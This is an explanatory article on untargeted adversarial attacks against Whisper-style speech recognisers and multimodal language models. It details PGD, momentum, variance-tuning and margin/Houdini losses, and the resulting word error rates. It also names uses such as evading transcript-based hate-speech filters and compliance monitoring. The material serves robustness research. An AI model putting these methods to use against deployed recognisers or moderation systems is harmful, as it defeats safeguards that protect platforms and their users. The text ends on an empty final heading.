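# Untargeted adversarial attacks on autoregressive speech and multimodal language models

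## What is an untargeted attack on a model that writes token by token?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output, while a person notices little or no change. The attack is untargeted when the attacker will accept any wrong output, rather than trying to produce a particular sentence.

*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) gives an early example in speech. A reader says "a great saint, Saint Francis Xavier", and the speech recogniser transcribes the clean recording as "a great saint saint francis zaviour", with one name wrong. After faint computed noise is added to the waveform, the same recogniser outputs "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir". To test whether people could hear such noise, Cisse and colleagues altered 100 recordings. They played about a hundred listeners the clean version, the altered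 version and a third clip, and asked which version the third clip repeated. The listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cisse and colleagues attributed the difference to chance, but with at least nine listeners per recording it could be slightly more than chance, so "barely audible" is the safer description of the noise.

Their recogniser calculated letter probabilities for each short slice of audio. An autoregressive model instead produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Whisper, the speech recogniser OpenAI released in 2022, works this way, and so do the language models that accept images or sound.

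### How the model turns sound or an image into text

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. The model processes sound in 30-second segments. A fixed calculation converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid of the energy in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 10 milliseconds. A neural network called the encoder turns this grid into a sequence of vectors, and a second network, the decoder, uses them to generate the text.

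The decoder starts from a few special tokens that mark the beginning of the transcript, the language and the task (transcription or translation). At each step, it uses the encoder's vectors and all the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which in Whisper has more than 50,000 entries. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. In the simplest scheme, greedy decoding, the system appends the most probable token and repeats the step. It stops when the most probable token is the end-of-sequence token, so the model's predictions also determine the length of the output.

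Multiplying the step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ is a text of $N$ tokens, the last of them the end-of-sequence token. When $y$ is the correct text, called the reference, this product is the reference likelihood. The usual untargeted attack searches for a perturbation that lowers it. Suppose a reference has five tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.99. The product is about 0.61. If a perturbation lowers only the second probability, from 0.8 to 0.01, the product falls below 0.01.

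Because the decoder's own output becomes its next input, one mistake can lead to others. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) give an example from Whisper in which a speaker says in Portuguese that the train reached the station ten minutes late. Whisper's transcript of the altered recording contains none of the original words, only a subtitling credit to the Amara.org community followed by thanks for watching. The researchers attribute this to the decoder falling back on generally likely text when the evidence from the sound weakens. Unlike a garbled transcript, this one has no grammar or spelling errors to alert a reader who doesn't have the recording.

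Multimodal language models put a similar encoder in front of an existing language model. The standard image example is LLaVA (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*), which combines the image encoder CLIP with the language model Vicuna. CLIP turns a picture into a set of feature vectors $Z_v$, and a trained matrix $W$ maps them to $H_v = W Z_v$, vectors of the same size as the ones the language model uses for words. The language model processes these "visual tokens" together with the user's question and writes an answer. The probability of the answer is again a product over tokens, now conditional on both the picture and the question.

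Audio models follow the same plan. The *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (2024) describes an encoder that starts from Whisper's weights and gives the language model, Qwen-7B, one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of audio. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) also uses a Whisper-based encoder, a projector and a text-trained language model, and adds a module that produces spoken replies.

For an attacker, the important feature of all these designs is that they take continuous input. Unlike a written word, a pixel or an audio sample can be changed by a tiny amount, and the attacker can use calculus to work out how that change affects the probability of every token.

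### What counts as success

Write $f(x)$ for the text the model produces from input $x$, and $\delta$ for the perturbation. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, state the two standard goals. An untargeted attack succeeds when

$$f(x + \delta) \neq y,$$

and a targeted attack succeeds when

$$f(x + \delta) = t,$$

where $t$ is a text that the attacker chose in advance and that differs from $y$. In both cases $\delta$ has to stay within a limit on its size, the perturbation budget. Any successful targeted attack therefore meets the untargeted goal as well, while an untargeted success says nothing about whether the attacker could have dictated the output.

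Taken literally, the untargeted condition is too easy to meet for long outputs. The clean transcript "zaviour" differs from the reference even without an attack. Nafez and colleagues therefore require an error rate far above the rate on clean audio. Studies of question answering can follow the literal condition more closely, since an answer is usually right or wrong. They report an attack success rate, typically the share of correct answers that the attack turns into wrong ones.

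An attack can also be untargeted in its goal even when its calculation uses a target sentence. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems* (2021), Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues tried to steer two recognisers towards randomly chosen sentences. With their simpler methods, the output almost never matched those sentences, but it no longer matched the speech either, so they classed these attacks as denial of service. Cisse and colleagues likewise used "Forty Two" as a decoy target in experiments they counted as untargeted.

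### Access to the model, and reuse of a perturbation

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how each audio sample or pixel affects the output. Anyone can have this access to Whisper because OpenAI published the weights. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the final text, sometimes with confidence scores. Fang and colleagues list black-box methods, built for targeted attacks, that need from about 1,500 to 300,000 queries. They work in a stricter setting that allows no queries, so the attacker prepares the perturbation on other models and relies on it also working on the target model.

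Real cases can fall between these descriptions. For example, a company may train a public recogniser further on its own data and keep the result private. Nafez and colleagues study this situation, in which the attacker has complete access to the public model and none to the private one.

A per-input perturbation is made for one recording or picture, so the attacker has to compute a new one for each input. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, needed about two minutes on a data-centre graphics processor to do this for a typical utterance with the medium-sized Whisper. To avoid repeating this computation, the attacker can optimise a single universal perturbation $\delta$ over a collection of training inputs and then add it to new inputs, though it usually loses some effect on each. A universal perturbation need not overlap with the speech. Raina, Ma and colleagues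 (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, place the same 0.64-second clip in front of every recording.

### How small the change is, and how large the error

Most studies limit the perturbation with a norm, a single number that measures its size. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any one sample or pixel, so a limit of $\epsilon$ means no value changes by more than $\epsilon$. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes, so a limit on it allows a larger change in one place if the changes elsewhere are smaller.

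Neither number means much to a listener until it stands next to the loudness of the speech. Audio studies therefore often give the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels, which Olivier and Raj define as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\lVert x \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}.$$

At 40 dB the logarithm equals 2, so the ratio is 100 and the perturbation has 1/100 of the signal's amplitude and 1/10,000 of its energy. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. Nafez and colleagues use a minimum SNR of 27 dB, which allows a perturbation with about 1/22 of the signal's amplitude, more than four times as much as at 40 dB. For a given recording, the $L_\infty$ and SNR measures can be converted into each other. In Olivier and Raj's experiments, an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.005 corresponded to an average SNR of 38 dB.

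Some papers report negative decibels, which can confuse comparisons. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) compares the loudest sample of the perturbation with that of the original, so its average of −31 dB means the perturbation's peak is about one thirty-fifth of the original's. This ratio of peaks does not translate directly into an SNR.

All of these measures approximate what a person would notice. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) report in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that perturbations of small magnitude are often obvious to listeners. They placed theirs where louder sounds at nearby frequencies mask them. SNR also averages over the whole clip, so noise that is inaudible under a vowel may stand out in a pause.

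On the output side, speech studies measure damage with the word error rate (WER):

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N},$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ count the substituted, deleted and inserted words in the best alignment of output and reference, and $N$ is the number of words in the reference. In the Francis Xavier example the reference has six words. The altered output replaces five of them, keeps "great" and inserts a stray "t", which makes six errors in six words, or 100%. The clean transcript has one error, or 17%.

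The word error rate (WER) can exceed 100% because there is no limit on the number of inserted words. If the reference is "stop the car" and the output is "stop the car thank you for watching", the recogniser got every spoken word right, but the four extra words divided by the three reference words give a WER of 133%. Żelasko and colleagues recorded 485.7% for one version of a recogniser at the loudest perturbation they tried. WER is therefore not the percentage of words lost, and a very high WER may reflect long runs of invented text.

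Radford and colleagues point out that WER also penalises formatting differences that a human reader would accept. On several datasets, they lowered WER by up to half by cleaning up the text before scoring. A reported rise in WER under attack is easiest to interpret when the study scores clean and attacked audio the same way.

### Why merely wrong output is useful

Carlini and Wagner wrote that untargeted audio examples are "usually not interesting", since turning "test sentence" into "test sentense" does little for an attacker. A year later, Qin and colleagues also noted that such attacks often cause only spelling errors. The objection is fair when the reader can correct the spelling, but weaker when a program searches transcripts for exact words. It does not apply at all to the Portuguese train example.

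The clearest use of an untargeted attack is to evade software that depends on a transcript. Olivier and Raj observe that a platform that filters hateful speech by transcribing uploads will miss any speech the recogniser fails to transcribe. Nafez and colleagues extend the argument to keyword search, audit logs and compliance monitoring. An attacker might also want to spoil captions or dictation. Raina and colleagues suggest that speakers could use the same technique as a jamming signal, to keep eavesdroppers from automatically transcribing their private recordings.

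Some of these uses are more practical than others. Someone who uploads a finished file can spend two minutes computing a perturbation for each sentence. Live dictation leaves no time for that, so an attacker needs a universal perturbation or a much faster method. If the attacker cannot alter the digital signal, the perturbation must also work when played through a loudspeaker and picked up by a microphone.

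### From the first attacks to Whisper

Qin and colleagues credit two 2017 papers, one by Gong and Poellabauer and the other *Houdini*, with the early untargeted attacks on speech recognition. Researchers soon turned to targeted attacks, which are harder. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech, a recogniser that labels audio frame by frame, output any sentence they chose, and in 2019 Qin and colleagues did the same to Lingvo, whose decoder writes its transcript step by step. Żelasko and colleagues returned to untargeted attacks in 2021 and compared DeepSpeech with an autoregressive Transformer, the type of network that Whisper also uses. Whisper, released in 2022, handled ordinary background noise well, but it was unclear whether it would also withstand noise designed to make it fail. Within weeks, Olivier and Raj tested every size of the model using projected gradient descent (repeated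 small steps that raise the model's error, each kept within the budget) and found that all of them were vulnerable.

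## How does lowering the reference likelihood make the output wrong?

Attackers work with the negative logarithm of the reference likelihood, which turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, x + \delta)$$

Each term is zero when the model gives the reference token a probability of one, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. This is the cross-entropy loss, which developers minimise when they train such a model. The attacker reverses the goal and looks for

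$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\delta),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Training changes the model's weights, whereas an attack leaves the weights alone and changes the input.

A higher loss causes errors indirectly, because the formula does not include the text the model will write. As the reference token becomes less probable, other tokens become more probable, and at some point one of them may overtake it.

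### Projected gradient descent, step by step

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gives the update that speech researchers still use:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. For example, a ten-second recording at 16,000 samples per second gives the attacker 160,000 numbers to adjust.

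The attacker first adds the current perturbation to the waveform and runs a forward pass with teacher forcing, which means giving the decoder the correct earlier tokens even if it would have written different ones. For example, the decoder gets the first four reference tokens when it computes the probability of the fifth. A Transformer decoder can process all the positions together, so one pass gives every probability in the sum.

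Next, backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the decoder, the encoder and the spectrogram calculation to the waveform. This gives the gradient of the loss, one number per audio sample. The software must be able to differentiate the spectrogram calculation, so Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) built a feature extractor that allows this in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*. Olivier and Raj optimise the waveform directly and get large error rates, as do Gao and colleagues. *Producing adversarial audio*, a tutorial on attacking Whisper, instead adjusts the magnitudes in the spectrogram and then rebuilds the waveform, on the grounds that optimising so many samples directly is unlikely to work well, though these results suggest that it does.

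The attacker then moves every sample by $\alpha$, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The loss is roughly linear for small steps, and this step raises the linear approximation the most of any step that changes no sample by more than $\alpha$. Faint noise can have a large effect because the small increases from each sample add up. If moving one sample this way raises the loss by only 0.00001 on average, moving all 160,000 raises it by about 1.6.

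The attack then projects the perturbation back within its limit. Under an $L_\infty$ limit, it clips each value of $\delta$ to the range $[-\epsilon, \epsilon]$. Under an $L_2$ limit, it scales down the whole perturbation if its norm is too large. The step under an $L_2$ limit also usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of its signs. An attacker who starts from a signal-to-noise ratio can calculate the clipping level $\epsilon$ for each recording. For their 27 dB limit, Nafez and colleagues set it to $\sqrt{P(x)/10^{2.7}}$, where $P(x)$ is the recording's mean power. A recording with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.1 then gets an $\epsilon$ of about 0.0045.

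The attacker repeats these steps many times because the gradient changes as the perturbation grows. Olivier and Raj use 200 repetitions with a step of one tenth of the limit. With signed steps of that size, a sample can reach its limit in ten repetitions, leaving 190 more in which it can change direction.

The attacker finds out whether the attack worked only after the last repetition. The model transcribes the altered recording by free-running decoding, with its own earlier tokens as context, and the attacker compares the transcript with the reference. For this step, Olivier and Raj keep Whisper's default beam search, which carries forward the five most probable partial transcripts instead of committing to one token at a time.

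Anyone implementing these attacks from the published formulas should check the signs. Gao and colleagues say they minimise the negative of the cross-entropy, but they print the update with a plus sign, which would make the reference more probable. The error rates they report imply that their code stepped in the opposite direction. *MORE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same negative loss with the correct minus sign.

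### Momentum, variance tuning and a mask for speech

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the one-step predecessor of PGD, computes the gradient once and moves every sample by the full $\epsilon$. Its iterative version takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) argued in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* that one step "underfits" the attacked model because the loss isn't linear over that distance, while many greedy steps "overfit" it and produce a perturbation that fails on other models.

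Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and takes the sign of that total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert_1}, \qquad x^{t+1} = x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

Dividing each gradient by its $L_1$ norm (the sum of the absolute values) stops an unusually large one from dominating the accumulated gradient. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how long past gradients count. When $\mu$ is zero, the method is the same as iterative FGSM, and when $\mu$ is one, every past gradient keeps its full weight. If the gradient on one audio sample changes sign at every step, PGD moves that sample back and forth. With momentum, the alternating signs largely cancel, and the sample moves in whatever direction remains.

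Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, add information from nearby inputs. Their method, VMI-FGSM, adds random noise to the current input to create, say, 20 neighbours, averages the gradients at those neighbours, and subtracts the gradient at the input itself. The difference,

$$v_t = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x^t + r_i) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(x^t),$$

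then corrects the gradient at the following step, before the momentum update. If the attacker applied the correction at the same point where they measured it, the two copies of the local gradient would cancel and leave exactly the neighbourhood average. Using it one step later gives an approximation to that average. The point is to follow slopes that persist over a small region and ignore those that exist at one exact input. It costs 21 gradient computations per step instead of one.

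Both methods come from image classification, and both mainly help a perturbation carry over to models the attacker didn't use. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, plain iteration already fooled the image classifier Inception v3 on 100% of images, so momentum couldn't raise the success rate. On a different classifier, Inception v4, momentum raised the success rate of the same images from 22.8% to 48.8%. Gao and colleagues applied both methods to speech and added a third, speech-aware gradient optimization (SAGO).

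SAGO changes the PGD step by multiplying the gradient by a mask before taking its sign:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left(\delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(M \odot \nabla_\delta \mathcal{L})\right)$$

The plus sign in the formula is correct because $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy. A voice activity detector, which separates speech from non-speech, supplies the mask $M$, with ones for speech and zeros elsewhere. The sign of zero is zero, so samples where the mask is zero never change. Gao and colleagues reason that speech segments matter to every recogniser, while recognisers may differ in how they respond to the rest. However, their detector only trims the beginning and end of a recording, so pauses inside a sentence still receive noise.

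The mask can't raise the highest loss reachable on the attacked model, because an $L_\infty$ budget applies to each sample separately, and leaving the silent samples unchanged doesn't free any budget for the others. Any benefit has to come from less audible noise or better transfer to other models.

### A larger loss need not mean more errors

For example, two attacks can raise the loss on a three-token reference by nearly the same amount, even though one mainly lowers the probability of the second token and the other lowers the probability of all three. The losses use natural logarithms.

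| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Loss | Reference likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean input | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.648 |
| Concentrated attack | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.51 | 0.081 |
| Spread attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 2.41 | 0.090 |

Under the concentrated attack, the second token has a probability of 0.1 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.9. If any of them exceeds 0.1, greedy decoding picks another token and the output is wrong. Under the spread attack, greedy decoding still produces the whole reference as long as the reference token is the most probable one at every position. For instance, the second token could have a probability of 0.4 and the other tokens 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The attacker has then cut the reference likelihood to less than a seventh of its clean value without changing the output.

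How far the loss can rise without causing an error depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. Greedy decoding always picks a token with a probability above 0.5, because the other tokens share less than 0.5. Since $-\log 0.5$ is about 0.69, a total loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct greedy transcript. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the reference token can in principle be the most likely one at any probability above 1/50,000, so an error at a given position is guaranteed only when the loss there exceeds about 10.8. Between 0.69 and 10.8 at a position, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the reference token is picked.

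Total loss is a worse guide to the number of errors in longer transcripts. Thirty reference tokens at a probability of 0.51 each give a total loss of about 20 and no errors, while twenty-nine at 0.9 and one at 0.1 give a total loss of about 5.4 and probably an error.

For this reason, Gao and colleagues describe cross-entropy in *MORE* as a differentiable proxy for the word error rate. An attacker can't use gradient ascent on the word error rate itself, because it stays flat while probabilities shift and then jumps when a word changes, so its gradient is zero or undefined. More generally, theory connects the training loss to accuracy in ordinary classification, but Cisse and colleagues knew of no such guarantee for the losses that speech recognisers use. They thought an attacker could expect at best a strong correlation between the loss and the error rate.

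That correlation is evidently strong enough for PGD to degrade every Whisper model's transcripts. A plausible reason is that, as *MORE* points out, an attack on accuracy can cause errors at many token positions, and a vast number of wrong transcripts would count as success. If almost any large enough disturbance causes errors, the attacker doesn't need a loss that tracks them exactly.

### Where the gradient pushes

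The gradient of the loss shows more precisely how the attack divides its effort. Let $z_j$ be the logit of token $j$, its score before the softmax. The probability of the reference token $y$ is then

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}.$$

Differentiating with respect to the reference token's logit gives $-1$ from the first term and $e^{z_y}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is $p_y$ again, from the second. For any rival $j$, only the second term contributes:

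$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = p_y - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j} = p_j$$

To raise the loss, the attack pushes the reference token's logit down with weight $1 - p_y$ and each rival's logit up in proportion to its current probability, so the strongest rivals get the strongest push. This fits what *Producing adversarial audio* reports, that lowering the probability of the original transcript moved probability to similar-sounding tokens. This uneven push also makes the spread attack above less likely to leave the output intact, because probability taken from the reference token tends to go to the rival already closest to overtaking it.

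The weight $1 - p_y$ is less helpful to the attacker because it grows as the reference token's probability falls, from 0.01 at a probability of 0.99 to 0.99 at a probability of 0.01. On the clean input in the three-token example, the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, so the second token gets half of the total. After the concentrated attack they are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, and the second token gets 82%, even though another token may have become more likely than the reference at that position much earlier in the attack.

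Taking the sign of the gradient doesn't correct this imbalance. Each audio sample affects many token positions, and its gradient is the sum of their contributions. When two positions push the same sample in opposite directions, the one with the larger contribution determines the sign. A position's contribution depends on both its weight and how strongly its logits respond to the sound. All else being equal, then, a position where the output is already wrong determines the sign over one where it is still correct.

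Spending the budget this way still raises the loss. If a rival has already overtaken the reference token, lowering that token's probability from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.3 to the loss. Lowering a reference token that is still the most likely from 0.9 to 0.09 adds the same amount, but only this second change can create a new error. Lowering an overtaken token further does help somewhat, because a wider lead for the rival makes the error more likely to survive beam search or a small change in the audio. However, it creates no errors elsewhere in the sentence unless the existing one spreads.

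### Margin losses and Houdini

An attacker can avoid this problem by measuring the contest between the reference token and its strongest rival directly. The margin at position $n$ is the difference between their logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$m_n = z_{y_n} - \max_{j \ne y_n} z_j = \log \frac{p(\text{reference token})}{p(\text{strongest rival})}$$

The margin is positive while the reference token leads and negative once the rival does. An untargeted margin attack minimises

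$$\sum_n \max(m_n, -\kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is a lead the attacker considers safe. Suppose the strongest rival of the second token has a probability of 0.6 after the concentrated attack. The margin there is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, or −1.8. With $\kappa = 1$, the maximum replaces it with −1, a constant whose gradient is zero. The attack stops pushing on the second token and turns to the other two.

A margin loss also has a weakness, because it gives every surviving position the same weight. A token with probability 0.999 that no permitted perturbation could change counts as much as a token whose strongest competitor is almost as likely. The strongest competitor can also change from step to step, so the attack starts raising the score of one wrong word and then switches to another. *MORE* uses a related difference, in probabilities rather than logits, but only to delay the end-of-sequence token.

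Cisse and colleagues applied the margin idea to whole transcripts and included the error rate itself. Let $g(x, y)$ be the model's score for transcript $y$, and let $\hat{y}$ be a competing transcript. Their Houdini loss is

$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\right] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y),$$

where $\gamma$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution and $\ell$ is the error measure the attacker cares about, such as the word error rate. When the reference is far ahead, the probability is close to zero. It is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, and it approaches one as the competitor pulls ahead. Houdini therefore never exceeds the error measure and converges to it when the attack succeeds, whereas cross-entropy keeps growing.

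The derivative with respect to the competitor's score is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \, e^{-(g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}))^2/2} \, \ell(\hat{y}, y),$$

and for the reference's score it is the same with a minus sign. For a given error, it is largest when the scores are equal and fades on either side, so a large lead for the competitor no longer attracts effort. There is a catch at the start of an untargeted attack. If the recogniser is right on the clean input, its prediction is the reference, the error is zero, and so is the whole loss. The attacker has to supply another transcript, such as the second-highest scorer or, in the speech experiment, the decoy "Forty Two".

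On 2,620 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of read audiobooks, the attack with the smallest perturbation produced a word error rate 2.3 times as high with the Houdini loss as with the recogniser's training loss. On a model that locates a person's joints in a photograph, the attack reduced the share of correctly located joints to zero in about 100 iterations with Houdini, but had not reached zero after 300 with the training loss. These are large differences for a change of loss alone. However, neither model was autoregressive. The recogniser was trained with a loss called CTC, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways of spreading a transcript over the slices of audio, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to Whisper.

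It is also unclear why Houdini did better on speech. Multiplying the whole gradient by a positive number doesn't change a signed step. For one recording and one fixed competitor, the bell-shaped factor and the word error rate are both such multipliers, so they have no effect on the step as long as the factor doesn't round to zero. The step simply lowers the score of the reference and raises the score of the competitor, "Forty Two". With signed steps, the improvement would therefore come from comparing the reference with a competitor, not from the direct link to the word error rate.

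### Teacher forcing and free-running decoding

PGD computes token probabilities under teacher forcing, with the correct earlier tokens as context, but the finished attack has to work when the model conditions on its own output. The two contexts are identical until the first error. If the reference token is the most probable at the first four positions under teacher forcing and a different token is most probable at the fifth, greedy free-running decoding will produce the same four correct tokens and then the same wrong one. So for greedy decoding, teacher forcing predicts exactly whether the output will depart from the reference, and where it will first do so.

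A lower reference likelihood does not determine what the model outputs after the first wrong token. In the three-token example, the correct third token keeps a probability of 0.9 under the concentrated attack, but that probability is computed with the correct second token as context. In actual use, the second token is the rival, and the probability of the correct third token could still be 0.9 or could be 0.2. The loss does not include a term for this probability.

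Sometimes the audio guides the decoder back to the correct transcript after an error, and the only mistake is one misspelt name. In other cases the decoder continues with a different sentence, as in the Portuguese train example. How often it recovers has to be measured experimentally, but the loss does not distinguish between the two outcomes.

The gap can help the attacker, because overturning one early token may cause many later errors even if the loss at those later positions barely moves. This suggests giving early positions more weight in the sum. In a targeted attack on Whisper, Olivier and Raj doubled the weight of the first token because they found it especially hard to push towards the sentence they wanted. An untargeted attack could do the same, although a strongly predicted first token may also be hard to change.

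Optimising the free-running output directly is difficult because greedy decoding selects one token and discards the rest. A small change in the input either leaves the selection as it was or switches it abruptly, so there's no useful gradient through the choice. Free-running decoding also produces tokens one at a time, which makes each iteration slower. A compromise is to decode freely every so often and compute the loss along the model's own output. The later stage of *MORE* works like this, although its aim is to lengthen the transcript.

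Beam search further weakens the link between lowering the reference likelihood and making the output wrong. A reference token can be less likely than another token at one position and still appear in the output, because the decoder keeps several partial transcripts and the one with the correct token may end up more probable. The decoder can also drop a reference token that was the most likely at its position, if a transcript that starts with a less likely token later becomes more probable. Olivier and Raj's results already include these effects, since they attacked under teacher forcing and scored the beam search output.

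### Which text serves as the reference

The text $y$ in the objective can be either a human transcript or the model's own output on the clean recording. Olivier and Raj, Nafez and colleagues, and Gao and colleagues all use the true transcript, which fits the way they measure success. But where the model already disagrees with the transcript on clean audio, the reference token starts with a low probability, so its weight in the logit gradient is close to one. For the recogniser that wrote "zaviour" for "Xavier", an attack against the true transcript would put its greatest weight on a name the recogniser had already got wrong. Differences in punctuation or capital letters can have the same effect, even though they may not count as errors when the researchers score the output.

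If the reference is the model's own clean output, produced by greedy decoding, every reference token starts out as the most probable one. The attacker also doesn't need a human transcript. But moving the model away from a wrong output can correct it. An attack that changed "zaviour" into "Xavier" would meet its own objective while lowering the word error rate from 17% to zero. The human transcript and the model's output are nearly the same when a recogniser makes few mistakes, so the choice between them matters more for difficult recordings and weak models.

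Either reference covers only one wording. If a person says "ten" and the model becomes more likely to write "10", the loss goes up but the meaning stays the same. The problem is worse for a language model that answers questions about a picture, because "a dog" and "it's a dog" may both be correct. An attack that lowers the likelihood of one answer can shift probability to the other.

The optimiser can also change the loss by altering the probability of a special token, such as one of Whisper's timestamps, without affecting any word. *Producing adversarial audio* therefore leaves the first four and last two tokens out of its loss. The last token ends the transcript, so an untargeted attacker who copies this setting loses one way of causing errors, which is to make that token less likely.

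Finally, an attacker can step towards a wrong text instead of away from the right one, as Żelasko and colleagues did with random sentences of about the same length. This gives the attack a specific wrong token to promote at each position, but the audio may barely support that token, whereas lowering the reference likelihood favours whichever wrong token is already likely. On their autoregressive recogniser, at an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.01, seven steps of PGD produced a word error rate of 22.6%, while a single FGSM step produced 65.3%, even though PGD is the stronger search and should do at least as much damage. This may be because FGSM moves every sample by the full limit, and so adds the loudest noise allowed, while seven smaller steps towards a distant sentence partly cancel. When they retrained the recogniser without label smoothing, a training technique that discourages extreme confidence,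 PGD produced 58.6% and FGSM 22.2%. A low error rate under a short attack can therefore mean that the attack searched poorly, not that the model is robust.

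## How much accuracy do speech recognisers lose?

On clean recordings of people reading books aloud, even the smallest Whisper model transcribes more than nine words in ten correctly. Olivier and Raj were the first to measure systematically how much of this accuracy remains under an untargeted attack. They attacked nine versions of Whisper, five multilingual and four English-only, on 75 utterances from the test-clean part of LibriSpeech, using 200 steps of PGD under an $L_2$ limit. The table gives their word error rates for the multilingual models and one non-Whisper recogniser.

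| Model | Parameters | Clean | White noise, 0 dB | PGD, 40 dB | PGD, 35 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 39 million | 5.8% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 103% |
| Whisper base | 74 million | 3.4% | 77.9% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| Whisper small | 244 million | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Whisper medium | 769 million | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% |
| Whisper large | 1,550 million | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% |
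| SpeechBrain transformer | 165 million | 2.4% | 89.1% | 63.2% | 75.9% |

At 35 dB, the perturbation has about 1/56 of the amplitude of the speech. It causes the tiny model to make more errors than there are words, and raises the large model's errors from about one in 60 words to nearly one in two. The English-only models do about as badly, with word error rates from 99.0% for tiny to 52.9% for medium.

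### Random noise as a control

The white-noise column shows that loudness doesn't explain these losses. At 0 dB, the noise has as much energy as the speech and about 3,000 times as much as a 35 dB perturbation, but it causes fewer errors in every Whisper model than PGD does at 35 dB. For the five multilingual models, PGD at 40 dB has 1/10,000 of the noise's energy, yet its error rates are 1.5 to 9.5 points higher.

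A rough calculation shows why random noise is so inefficient. In the earlier example, each of 160,000 audio samples was moved in the direction that raises the loss, and each move added 0.00001, for a total of 1.6. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical net change is only about 0.004, because random steps add up with the square root of their number. Random noise would then need about 400 times the amplitude to have the same effect. The measured ratio is nearer 100, but the linear approximation can't hold for noise as loud as the speech, and noise that loud also covers up the words.

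The SpeechBrain model was trained on LibriSpeech, which has 960 hours of audio, while Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours. Under PGD its error rate is almost the same as Whisper small's, but in white noise it is 89.1%, compared with 52.0% for Whisper small. Whisper's larger training set therefore seems to have made it much more tolerant of random noise but hardly more resistant to PGD. This is only one comparison model, and it had the advantage of being tested on the kind of recording it was trained on.

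With 75 utterances, differences of a point or two mean little. Olivier and Raj describe the loss at 35 dB as 48 to 99 percentage points, but in their table the large model lost 43.7. They also give the louder setting as 30 dB in the method section and 35 dB in the results.

A second set of attacks suggests that the $L_2$ figures are too low. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.0015, for which Olivier and Raj report an average SNR of 49 dB, the error rate was 104% for tiny and 38.8% for large. This attack caused more errors on all ten models than the $L_2$ attack at 40 dB. A perturbation at 49 dB also satisfies a 40 dB limit, so if the reported SNRs are right, the $L_2$ attack failed to find stronger perturbations within its limit.

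### The 2026 comparison

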